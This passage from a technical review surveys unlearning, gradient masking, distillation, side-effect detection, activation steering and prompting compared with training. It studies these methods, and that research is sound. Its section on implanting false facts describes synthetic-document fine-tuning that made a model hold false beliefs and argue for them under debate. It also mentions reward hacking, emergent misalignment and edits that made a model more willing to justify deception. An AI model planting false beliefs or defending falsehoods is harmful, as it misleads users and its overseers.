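Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used three published methods to choose the 10% of MLP value vectors most relevant to a set of facts about invented authors, then tried to remove the facts by changing only those vectors. Choosing 10% at random gave a better balance between forgetting those facts and retaining other knowledge in both models they tested.

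The published methods might have chosen the wrong place, so Lee, Hwang and colleagues next ran a test in which they knew the right one. They trained a model on the facts to be kept, then taught it the facts to be forgotten while updating only a random 10% of the value vectors. They then unlearned those facts in either the same vectors or a different random 10%. Across four unlearning objectives, two models and five random draws, no difference between the two conditions was statistically significant (every p-value was above 0.3). Five draws could miss a modest advantage, but the scores were also very close. With negative preference optimisation on Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, the trade-off score was 0.619 for the original vectors and 0.625 for the others.

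The two studies used different facts (from pretraining in one, taught by fine-tuning in the other) and different units (whole MLP blocks in one, scattered vectors in the other). But the difference in what they measured probably matters most. Lee, Hwang and colleagues mainly scored the models' output, including how much of an answer they had to supply before the model completed the rest. When they unlearned at the wrong site, the vectors that had learned the facts were frozen, so the facts were still there. An equally good score there therefore means that another part of the network can cancel the facts without removing them, as Hase and colleagues' results on editing would suggest.

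In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) ran a relearning test on knowledge whose location in the weights was known. They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on text that included personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's details update only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. General text could update all the weights. Three groups then became the forget set and the other three the retain set.

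Each unlearning method was scored on how well its changes targeted the weights that held the unwanted details, where 1 means perfect targeting and 0.5 means none. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three current methods was SimNPO, a form of negative preference optimisation, which scored only 0.515. Plain gradient difference scored 0.915 when it was given the weights for the forget set and restricted to them. SimNPO's outputs nevertheless looked almost as good.

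Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned models on other people's details and asked them 200 times for the unlearned details. Models edited with AlphaEdit, which is designed to protect other facts, or MemFlex, which chooses modules by their gradients, leaked many of the email addresses. Models edited with SimNPO leaked fewer, and those edited with the method that was given the location of the right weights leaked the fewest. But for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO resisted leaks as well as the method given the location.

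This supports a modest version of Guo and colleagues' claim. The location of an edit can affect whether knowledge returns, even when it makes little difference to the outputs. But the comparison changed the objective as well as the location. Running gradient difference on an equal number of randomly chosen weights would show how much of the benefit came from location. The experiment also stored the unwanted details in separate weights from the details to be kept, which ordinary training does not guarantee. Boglioni and colleagues suggest that developers who must train on sensitive data might do better to confine it to chosen weights from the start.

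### Building a part that can be deleted

Gradient routing does this during training. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control which parts of a network learn from which data. Let $a$ be a layer's activations, and let $m$ be a mask with a 1 for each activation that may pass on a learning signal and a 0 for each that may not. The layer outputs

$$x = m\,a + (1 - m)\,\mathrm{stop}(a)$$

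where $\mathrm{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but blocks the gradient. The output is therefore just $a$, and the model's prediction does not change. During the backward pass, only the activations with a mask of 1 send corrections back to the weights that produced them.

For unlearning, they use this in three steps:

1. **Expand.** Add extra neurons to certain layers.
2. **Route.** Train the model from scratch on all the data. On selected words in the unwanted texts, lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes below zero, so that the extra neurons do most of the learning.
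3. **Ablate.** Delete the extra neurons, then fine-tune briefly on the retain set to repair the damage.

Developers can leave unwanted texts out of the training data, but they rarely find all of them. Cloud and colleagues think routing can also work on unwanted texts that nobody labelled. Once the extra neurons have learned something useful for predicting the labelled texts, they help predict the unlabelled ones too. This reduces the prediction error, so the other neurons have less to learn. The researchers call this absorption. In one model, they routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream, and words such as "Oregon" and "Texas" also became associated with that dimension.

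The researchers tested the three steps on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, treating stories that mentioned forests or trees as unwanted. When some of the unwanted stories were unlabelled, routing removed more than filtering did, even after the model was retrained on 64 of them. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and this damage grew with the amount of text routed. When all the unwanted stories were labelled, filtering held up best against retraining, and routing did no better than RMU after adjusting for the general damage.

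One experiment routed 20 virology-related words to reserved neurons in a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting those neurons at first raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.94, slightly more than on the target text. After a short repair and retraining on two target documents, the loss was 0.03 above its original value on ordinary text and 0.18 above it on the target text. So some of the removal lasted, but much less than the losses just after deletion suggested.

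*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) changes the procedure to reduce this damage. Blocking the gradient at an activation also cuts off the signal to everything before it. The paper's method, selective gradient masking, calculates all the gradients normally and then discards those for the weights that should not change. It reserves a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer, and handles the training text in three ways.

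| Training text | Parts used for the prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | The whole network | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as safe | Everything except the reserved part | Only the others |
| Unlabelled | The whole network | All of them |

During training on the safe text, the rest of the network learns to work without the reserved weights, which the developer sets to zero at the end. A copy saved before this step keeps the knowledge, so one training run can produce a full version for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else.

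Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. For gradient masking, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons per layer for biology. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another that also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then trained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until its loss on biology matched that of a model trained on everything. This took 50 steps after RMU, 325 after the narrower filter, and 350 after the broader filter or gradient masking.

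The gradient-masked model may have taken 350 steps to relearn the removed knowledge partly because it was slightly weaker overall. Shilov and colleagues compared it with a less trained version of the narrowly filtered model that had the same general ability, and the two relearned at about the same rate in the later stages. Masking seems to resist relearning about as well as filtering, and far better than RMU.

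The loss in general ability was equivalent to training with 5% or 6% less computation. The filtered models did better than the unfiltered one on general subjects because they had the same amount of training, but less of it was on biology. On subjects close to biology, masking preserved more than the broader filter and less than the narrower one, but it left the model worse at biology itself than either filter did.

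The method's main advantage is that it works even when some labels are missing. In a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues hid the labels on a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained with 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. But the experiments measured only the loss on text, and the trend may not continue in current models, which are thousands of times larger.

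### How filtering and distillation compare

Filtering the training data is the usual standard for removal, because a model can't contain knowledge that was never in its training data. In practice, a developer has to choose between missing some unwanted text and discarding useful text. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that caught 98% of hazardous biology text, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Using it would have discarded over 8% of the training data.

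A developer who already has a trained model can't use filtering or masking without repeating the original training, but can use distillation, which trains a new model to imitate the outputs of an old one. Lee, Foote and colleagues first unlearn the unwanted ability in the old model, then train a student with random weights to match its outputs on ordinary unlabelled text. In the small example with 100 facts, the student would be trained on only zeros for those facts, so it couldn't learn the values of $f_i$.

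Distilling the unlearned model into a student made relearning much slower for all three unlearning methods tested, and in some cases nearly as slow as after data filtering. But the student can only be as good as its teacher. On arithmetic, RMU left the teacher with 62% accuracy on the problems it was meant to still solve and 6.8% on the unwanted ones, compared with 80% and 1.3% for a method that makes the model's answers as uncertain as possible. The RMU model's student was also less resistant to relearning.

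Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. The student's starting weights are

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its size. When $\alpha$ is 0, nothing changes, and when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, the student starts from random weights. Values in between save computation but leave more of the old knowledge in place. At the strongest setting, Lee, Foote and colleagues report the same resistance to relearning as in a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computation.

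| Approach | When it happens | Labels needed | Main cost | Resistance to relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning alone | After training | A small forget set and retain set | Some loss of other abilities | Usually low |
| Unlearning, then distillation | After training | Under 0.01% of the training data | Much or all of a new training run | Close to filtering in small models |
| Gradient masking | During training | Part of the data; some errors do little harm | About 5% to 6% of the computation | Close to filtering in small models |
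| Filtering | Before training | All of the data, accurately | Useful text lost along with the unwanted text | High if few texts slip through |

The entry for distillation is based mainly on tests of a model with 100 million parameters, though Lee, Foote and colleagues also report an improvement on a more realistic benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Shilov and colleagues point out that even when knowledge has been removed from the weights, a user who already has the missing information can put it in the prompt, and the model may then be able to use it. Other researchers have found this problem in models trained on filtered data, and Shilov and colleagues expect it with gradient masking too.

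## Can side effects be predicted or found before release?

Developers can find many common side effects before release and roughly predict some of them, but rare ones are still easy to miss. Developers usually check for side effects by running the same benchmarks before and after an intervention, which measures only what the benchmarks' designers thought to test. Many benchmarks also score only a single token of each answer, so they miss changes in longer text.

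Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, used ROME to make ten factual edits to Llama 3 8B. They first measured how likely the edited model was to agree with statements from Persona, a dataset covering 135 traits and opinions. The probability of agreement changed by only about 0.015 on average, which suggested that the edits had hardly affected the model's character. But when the model wrote freely, it often brought up Albania or the Soviet Union on unrelated subjects, and it turned ordinary prompts into psychological questionnaires. Someone designing a benchmark beforehand would be unlikely to test for these behaviours.

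### Comparing two models without a fixed test

Pope and colleagues found these changes with a procedure that leaves open what the difference might be:

1. Collect prompts on many subjects and sort them into groups of similar ones.
2. Have the original model and the changed model answer every prompt, with the same sampling settings.
3. For each group, show a language model 20 responses from each of the two models and ask it to describe how they differ. This description is the hypothesis.
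4. Show a second language model the hypothesis and a response to a new prompt, without revealing which model wrote it. The second model rates from 0 to 100 how well the response fits the description of the original model.
5. Repeat the rating on 80 to 400 responses, and keep the hypothesis only if the ratings separate the two models better than chance.
6. Summarise the surviving hypotheses as a short list of themes.

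The AUC measures separation as the probability that a random response from the original model gets a higher rating than a random response from the changed one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. If a hypothesis is useless, its AUC over $N$ ratings varies around 0.5 by about $1/\sqrt{3N}$, or 0.029 for 400 ratings. Among 135 useless hypotheses, about seven would pass an ordinary 5% test by luck. Pope and colleagues therefore apply a correction that keeps the expected share of false hypotheses among the accepted ones below 5%.

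One test of whether the procedure finds real changes used a Gemini model secretly instructed to answer as someone with a particular trait, such as a desire for wealth or a belief in Hinduism. Each of 36 traits was tested using only prompts about the other 35. Every run produced at least one hypothesis that matched the trait, and on average 65% of the prompt groups produced one. The share was 88% for a desire to influence the world but 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights, probably because the model tended not to express that view.

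### What the comparison found

Pope and colleagues applied the procedure to three real interventions. Besides Persona, they used the TruthfulQA questions and BOLD, a set of sentence openings from Wikipedia. The table shows how many hypotheses passed the blind test, averaged over three runs.

| Intervention | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) | Average AUC of those that passed |
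|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 | 0.70–0.74 |
| Ten ROME edits | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 | 0.63–0.71 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 | 0.58–0.59 |

The first intervention, reasoning distillation, trained a Llama model on written reasoning from DeepSeek, a stronger model. As expected, the new model reasoned step by step and kept to the subject. It was also more likely to reject harmful ideas, accept human oversight and describe itself as an AI without goals of its own. Pope and colleagues suggest that these side effects came from DeepSeek's own training on human feedback. On statements about narcissism, the model's rate of agreement rose by only 0.036, but its responses changed from blunt opinions to analysis of the terms. The hypothesis describing this change had an AUC of 0.90.

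The ROME-edited model's drift towards Albania probably came from an edit whose new answer was "Tirana". The edited model described entertainers as political exiles and prisoners, often with Soviet or Albanian connections. The hypothesis describing this change had an AUC of 0.88 on the group of prompts it came from, but only 0.56 on other groups. The usual specificity score was 80%, which showed that the edits had damaged similar facts, but not what the model would say instead.

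Pope and colleagues also report that the edited model was more willing to justify harm and deception, but the evidence for this is weaker. The examples they give have AUCs of around 0.6. Each hypothesis also describes several differences at once, and they did not test these separately, so the second model may have recognised the edited model by something else in the description.

Although there was apparently little to find in the unlearned model, the first language model still wrote a plausible description for every Persona group, including one that said the unlearned model had become less utilitarian. All 135 descriptions failed the blind test. A less sensitive test does not explain this result, because Pope and colleagues had collected 400 ratings per description, twice as many as for the ROME edits. Comparing a model with an exact copy of itself would be a cleaner check, because unlearning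 may have changed some of these responses.

On BOLD, the unlearned model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or got facts wrong. None of the hypotheses mentioned Harry Potter. The effect was mild (the highest AUC was 0.644), but a developer who used only Persona would have missed it.

The results also depend on the rating model. When Pope and colleagues tried two alternatives, the average number of hypotheses that passed for the ROME edits fell from 29 to 14 with one and 17 with the other. But with all three rating models, distillation came out as the largest change and unlearning as the smallest.

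Rare failures are a more serious gap. Suppose the changed model misbehaves in a share $r$ of its responses, the rating model recognises every case, and all other responses look the same as before. Then

$$\text{AUC} = r \times 1 + (1 - r) \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{r}{2}$$

With 400 ratings, the weakest hypotheses that passed had an AUC of about 0.57, which corresponds to misbehaviour in 14% of responses. Detecting misbehaviour in 1% of responses would take about 80,000 ratings. The procedure also covers only short responses to single prompts, so it can't find problems that develop over a conversation. The language models that write and test the hypotheses cost only about $0.09 per hypothesis, or $18 for all 200.

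### How steering one behaviour changes others

An open-ended comparison requires a model that has already been changed. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) asked whether a developer could predict the side effects of steering without steering the model. They first measured how steering each of many behaviours affected the others, so that they could check predictions against the results.

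Ong and colleagues listed 67 behaviours, from giving minimal answers to detecting harmful intent, and computed a steering direction for each in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Between 47 and 52 of these directions, depending on the model, reliably changed the behaviour they were computed for. For each one, they found the range of strengths that left the text coherent, then generated responses to 96 prompts at five strengths. A judge model scored every response on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

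If $M_{ij}$ is the average slope of the score for behaviour $j$ as the strength of steering towards behaviour $i$ increases, and $w_i$ is the width of the range of strengths, then the side effect is

$$\Delta_{ij} = w_i M_{ij}$$

For example, a slope of 6 points per unit of strength over a range of 0.04 gives a side effect of 0.24 points.

Steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others, with 33% to 50% of pairs of behaviours showing a statistically significant effect. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and a few exceeded a full point. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised the score for initiative by 1.09 points. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, though this control was small. A trade-off between elaborate and terse answers accounted for about 64% of the variance.

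The effects were often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs, as in this example.

Steering directions are commonly compared by their cosine. The cosine is the same in either order, so it must predict the same effect for each direction on the behaviour the other one targets. In these tests, even the best version of the method explained at most 23% of the variance. A low cosine with the refusal direction also didn't show that a direction was safe, because the cosine had no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusal.

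### Predicting the size and direction of a side effect

Ong and colleagues' own method represents the two behaviours differently. The steered behaviour has its steering direction $v_i$, while the affected behaviour has a probe $r_j$, trained to predict the judge's score from activations a few layers later. A matrix $W$, fitted to ordinary unsteered text, estimates how a change at the first layer carries through to the second. The prediction is

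$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j$$

As a small example, let $W$ be the identity. Suppose thoroughness has the steering direction $(1, 0)$ and the probe $(1, -0.5)$, while disclosing uncertainty has the steering direction $(0, 1)$ and the probe $(0.5, 1)$. Steering towards thoroughness changes disclosing uncertainty by $(1, 0) \cdot (0.5, 1) = 0.5$. Steering towards disclosing uncertainty changes thoroughness by $(0, 1) \cdot (1, -0.5) = -0.5$. The two steering directions are at right angles, so their cosine would predict no effect of either on the other.

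Among the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. Always guessing the more common direction was right 50% to 58% of the time, and cosine similarity was right 66% to 75% of the time. On matched cases, the difference between the method and cosine similarity was too small to distinguish from zero. However, the method ranked side effects better than cosine similarity did, and it also works for behaviours that have a probe but no working steering direction.

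The size of a side effect depended more on which behaviour was affected than on which was steered. The affected behaviour alone explained 34% to 49% of the variance in size, and the steered behaviour alone explained 5% to 15%. Some behaviours are therefore easy to disturb whichever behaviour is steered. When Ong and colleagues ranked behaviours by how much they had changed in earlier steering experiments, 42% to 54% of the top five had large side effects, compared with 25% to 34% for their own method. A developer who steers the same model repeatedly would benefit from keeping a list of its sensitive behaviours.

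None of these predictions is good enough to declare an intervention safe. The method flagged a tenth of the effects, and these included only about a fifth of those that turned out to be largest. The results also cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours with accurate probes, and they depend on the judge model. When an author rated responses to check the judge, the two agreed well enough to meet the study's standard for only 4 of 15 behaviours.

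### What a small dose predicts

A developer can learn more by trying a weak version of the intervention. Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Memory Localization*, tested this with 3,000 questions from nine datasets, mostly on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. For each question, they computed directions from statements of the right and wrong answers and added them to the activations at layer 7 or 11. They measured the effect by the answer margin:

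$$m = \log p(\text{right answer}) - \log p(\text{wrong answer})$$

They measured it on prompts about the same fact, neighbouring facts, and general knowledge. For a question about how long a polarised sample takes to relax, one neighbouring fact was the sample's relaxation constant, and one item of general knowledge was the name of Newton's first law.

A direction counted as reaching its target if, at a strength of 0.25 or 0.5 with either sign, it moved the margin the intended way by more than 0.175. Jing and colleagues set this threshold at the level that only 5% of random interventions exceeded. For a one-token answer, a shift of 0.175 changes the odds by just 19%.

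Even by this lenient standard, the best method reached the target in only 13.1% of cases at layer 7, compared with 9.5% for random directions. The random figure is above 5% because each direction had several chances to pass. The difference of 3.6 percentage points is statistically clear but small. When successes that damaged neighbouring facts or general knowledge are excluded, the rates fall to 12.3% and 8.9%. The best methods did better in two other small models, reaching 32.0% in Qwen3.5-2B and 21.4% in Ministral-3-3B, while random directions stayed near 10%.

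Jing and colleagues then tried to predict what would happen at strengths of 0.25 and 0.5. Predictions based on the original margins, the method and the subject had an average AUC of 0.686 over eight outcomes. Adding static measures of location, such as how well the activations separated right answers from wrong ones, raised it to 0.688. Replacing those measures with the model's response at a strength of 0.1 raised it to 0.848. This fits the earlier evidence that finding a signal does not ensure control over it.

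The small dose was useful even without a trained predictor. The change in the neighbouring facts' margin at a dose of 0.1 predicted later damage to those facts with an AUC of 0.840, compared with 0.858 for a trained predictor that used all the inputs. The small dose was less informative about whether the intervention would reach its target, with an AUC of 0.708 compared with 0.815 for the trained predictor.

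### When to leave the model alone

Jing and colleagues used the small dose to decide how strongly to intervene and whether to intervene at all. They define the utility of a strength $\alpha$ as the gain on the target minus any losses elsewhere:

$$u(\alpha) = \text{target gain} - \text{neighbour loss} - \text{general loss}$$

A predictor estimates this utility and the probability $p$ of reaching the target without damage. The strength then gets the score

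$$\hat{u}(\alpha) + 0.1\,\hat{p}(\alpha) - 0.01\,|\alpha|$$

The rule picks the strength with the highest score, or abstains if no score is above zero. Suppose a strength of 0.25 has a predicted utility of 0.08 and a $\hat{p}$ of 0.3. Its score is $0.08 + 0.03 - 0.0025$, or about 0.11. If a strength of 0.5 has a predicted utility of −0.03 and a $\hat{p}$ of 0.1, its score is −0.025. The rule picks 0.25, and would abstain if 0.5 were the only option.

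On 100 new questions, the rule abstained in 45.4% of cases when the aim was to suppress the right answer and 39.1% when the aim was to strengthen it. Compared with using one fixed strength for every case, it reduced the rate of damage to neighbouring facts from 6.0% to 1.8% for suppression and from 5.2% to 2.2% for strengthening. The rate of success without damage stayed about the same despite the abstentions. The rule needed about 2.6 trials per case on average, while testing every strength would have taken 26.

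The fixed strength was a weak baseline, though, because it did worse than no intervention. The rule did only slightly better than no intervention for suppression, and not significantly better for strengthening. All the models had between 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, and the main results concern answer margins. When Jing and colleagues let Qwen3-1.7B write freely, steering often changed the text, but none of the computed directions corrected a wrong answer.

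### An order for testing

Nobody has tested these methods together, but they suggest a sensible order, with the cheap tests first. For a developer who wants to steer a model away from flattery, it might look like this:

1. **Try a small dose.** Steer at about a fifth of the planned strength and measure excess praise, earned praise and willingness to update on evidence. If earned praise is already falling as fast as excess praise, a stronger dose will probably make things worse.
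2. **Test neighbouring behaviours at several strengths.** Include behaviours that this model is known to change easily, and test refusal directly. In Jing and colleagues' experiments, about three-quarters of the directions that ever worked cleanly did so at only one of the strengths tested, so a good result at one strength says little about the next.
3. **Run an open-ended comparison at the chosen strength.** Use prompts from the model's intended use as well as general ones. If a surprising difference appears, write a specific test for it and run that on new prompts.
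4. **Proceed or abstain.** Compare the results with limits set before the first test. If no strength meets them, leave the model unsteered or try another kind of intervention.

A developer can also give a small dose of a model edit or a LoRA adapter by multiplying the stored update by a fraction before adding it to the weights. The developer should test a small dose of the same intervention they plan to use, because Jing and colleagues found that steering trials predicted the results of ROME edits poorly. Fine-tuning needs particular care at the third step, since emergent misalignment can appear in answers on subjects far from the training data.

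## Which intervention should be chosen for which change?

A developer who controls the prompt should usually try a well-written instruction before changing anything inside the model. In direct comparisons, instructions have matched or beaten most internal interventions. But a prompted change often fails when a user argues against it, and people who download the weights don't get the prompt, so some changes require training. The best evidence comes from a few studies that tried several interventions on the same task. Scores from separate papers are hard to compare because the models and tests differ as well as the methods.

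### Implanting a false fact in three ways

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B accept 24 false facts, grouped by how plausible they would be to the model.

| Category | Example | What the model already knows |
|---|---|---|
| After the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
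| Before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of what really happened |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that contradicts it on inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true. This settles questions that the bare claim leaves open, such as whether an inverse cube law would change the length of the year. They then implanted the fact in three ways:

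- **Prompting.** Claude wrote 20 system prompts designed to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the one that worked best.
- **Model editing.** They split the description into single-sentence claims, such as a change in the best temperature for baking cakes from 350°F to 450°F, and inserted these with AlphaEdit, which tries to change weights only along directions that stored facts hardly use.
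- **Synthetic document fine-tuning.** A language model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents consistent with the fact. The researchers trained a LoRA adapter on these and on 40,000 ordinary web pages. They also put a marker at the start of each synthetic document. Without the marker and the web pages, the model tended to mention the fact in answers to unrelated questions.

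Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" to mean how closely an implanted fact behaves like knowledge from the original training. They measure it with three kinds of test.

**Generality** tests use tasks that involve the fact only indirectly. A model taught that cakes should be baked at 450°F might be asked to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. A judge model classifies each response as consistent with the false fact or the true one, and excludes ambiguous responses.

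To test **robustness**, the researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns.

**Internal representation** tests use a probe trained on the activations for ordinary true and false statements. The implanted fact passes if the probe classifies it as true and the real fact as false.

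Prompting and document training both did well on generality, except when the facts were egregiously false. The models used the false facts when writing code and when making estimates several logical steps removed from those facts. Under pressure, prompted models often abandoned the facts, while document-trained models mostly kept them and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent that they were true. AlphaEdit did poorly on tests of both generality and resistance to pressure.

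A prompted belief probably collapses because the weights still contain the old fact. When a challenge contradicts the prompt, the model can fall back on what it learned in training. One of the tests is somewhat unfair to prompting because it uses one instruction to contradict another. The debate is a better guide to ordinary use, and prompted models often abandoned the new belief there too.

AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect or consequence of a fact without the rest. Each edit connects one subject to one answer, so it doesn't train the model to use that answer when writing code or estimating a budget. Document training does, because different documents cover different consequences of the fact. Slocum and colleagues found that training on varied documents generalised better than training on paraphrases of the original description. AlphaEdit was also at a disadvantage because it was designed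 for single facts, not detailed stories.

Document training was less reliable at implanting egregious facts than more plausible ones. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Up to 1,200 tokens of critical reasoning before each answer made almost no difference to six facts implanted in Qwen3-32B, two of them egregious.

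The standard probe classified most prompted facts as true, even though the model abandoned the same facts when challenged, so probing can't replace testing a fact by arguing with the model. Slocum and colleagues also trained stricter probes to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. These caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all the document-trained facts dated after the training data ended and three of the five dated before. The model may still believe a fact that a stricter probe catches. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text did, and the probe may have responded to that.

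Later work has found limits to both methods. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) adapts these tests to a belief about reward hacking, and reports that document training did not prevent emergent misalignment when the model later learned to exploit flaws in its tasks. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) cautions that a document-trained model could be playing a role or hold the belief only in some contexts.

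*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combines prompting with training. It trains a model on 200 to 500 documents per fact, with the fact stated in a tagged part of the system prompt, so that the model learns to write as if anything stated there is true. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the trained model still abandoned the facts in longer arguments, whereas models that had learned them through ordinary document training did not.

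### Prompting, training and steering on the same concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of methods on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The task was to make Gemma-2-2B or Gemma-2-9B include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A judge model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for inclusion of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three.

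The methods that needed training data had 144 examples per concept. For the steering methods, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on each of ten instructions, used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and reported the score on the other five. They also measured how well many of the methods detected a concept in existing text.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
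|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (trained low-rank change to the activations) | 0.741 | – |
| Fine-tuning all weights (2B model and 20 concepts only) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Mean difference | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

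The linear probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst steering methods, which is further evidence that a signal can be easy to detect without being useful for steering. Prompting's score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while ReFT-r1 did slightly worse on the larger model. Prompting may therefore have a bigger advantage on models that follow instructions well. But every task in AxBench requires the model to add something, so the ranking may not apply to removing a behaviour.

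Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels partly explain the sparse autoencoder result. A language model had labelled each feature from text that activated it, and the labels often described particular words instead of broader ideas. Wu and colleagues then used the training examples to choose the feature that best detected each concept, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

### Was the method or the choice of feature at fault?

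Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that sparse autoencoders had not been tested fairly. They relabelled the features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag posts with subjects such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured how often it was active in each post and found the tag that this frequency predicted best. They left out tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with little apparent effect on the output, then kept the 50 best matches.

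The steering method fixed the chosen feature's activation at a set value throughout the text. On tags from several forums, its average AxBench score for Gemma-2-9B was about as high as the LoRA score that Wu and colleagues had reported, but lower than the score for prompting. One of the two layers tested was not used to develop the method, so tuning to the other layer does not fully explain the result.

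As a baseline, they steered with 100 randomly chosen features under the old labels, and the scores were close to the original AxBench results. The improvement therefore probably did not come from how they applied and tuned the steering. The features they selected also worked better than random ones when both kept their old labels, so choosing better features helped even without new labels.

Some of the gain comes from easier concepts, though. The new labels were simpler, and prompting also scored higher on them. Jørgensen and Hansen did not run LoRA on these labels, so its score might have risen too. The description "close to LoRA" therefore compares their results on easier concepts with LoRA's results on harder ones.

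The two papers also address different practical questions. AxBench starts with a concept and looks for a way to produce it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen start with thousands of features and keep those with a clear label. A developer who wants a model to write about baseball may well find a suitable feature among the 50 best matches, but a feature for flattery may not be there. Jørgensen and Hansen also could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with its sparse autoencoders.

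The dispute shows that a low steering score can result from the feature or its label rather than the steering method. A developer should try several features and check how each one changes the output before giving up on sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call this kind of steering "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for research than for products. In one of their examples, the steered model scored 1.5 out of 2 for a response that correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned the user about excessive drinking.

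### Control and coherence

A single score for each method doesn't show how much coherence the developer gives up for control. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, measured control and coherence separately in four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3 8B. They used 210 open-ended prompts and ten simple topics, such as yoga, coffee and San Francisco. They counted an intervention as successful if the topic appeared in the next 30 tokens, and used a judge model to rate the text's coherence.

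Besides probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders, they tested a way of steering through the logit lens. The lens gives a score $z_i$ for every token, and they replaced the score for a token such as "yoga" with

$$z_i' = \alpha \max(z)$$

If the highest score is positive and $\alpha$ is above 1, the chosen token now has the highest score. An approximate inverse of the unembedding matrix converts the scores back into an activation vector. The tuned lens works the same way but adds a learned transformation for each layer.

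While coherence stayed within one standard deviation of normal, the logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time and the tuned lens about 60%. The other internal methods generally gave a worse trade-off between success and coherence, though ReFT-r1 was competitive in Gemma-2-2B, the only model where it could be tested. Prompting gave a better trade-off than any internal method in the three models that could follow instructions. Every method produced repetition at excessive strengths; for example, a model steered towards yoga through the logit lens named its favourite song as "Yoga, Yoga, Yoga".

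The lens methods had an advantage because each topic was a word or short phrase. They can't be applied directly to "write in French", which has no single token, and the same would be true of flattery. On religious language, gendered language and French, prompting was generally best and no internal method was consistently good. The probes classified their training and test examples perfectly but steered poorly, which Bhalla and colleagues attribute to accidental patterns in the examples.

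To compare two methods, a developer should plot success against coherence at several strengths of each. One method is clearly better only if its success is higher at every acceptable level of coherence. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much incoherent text is acceptable in the application.

### Combining interventions

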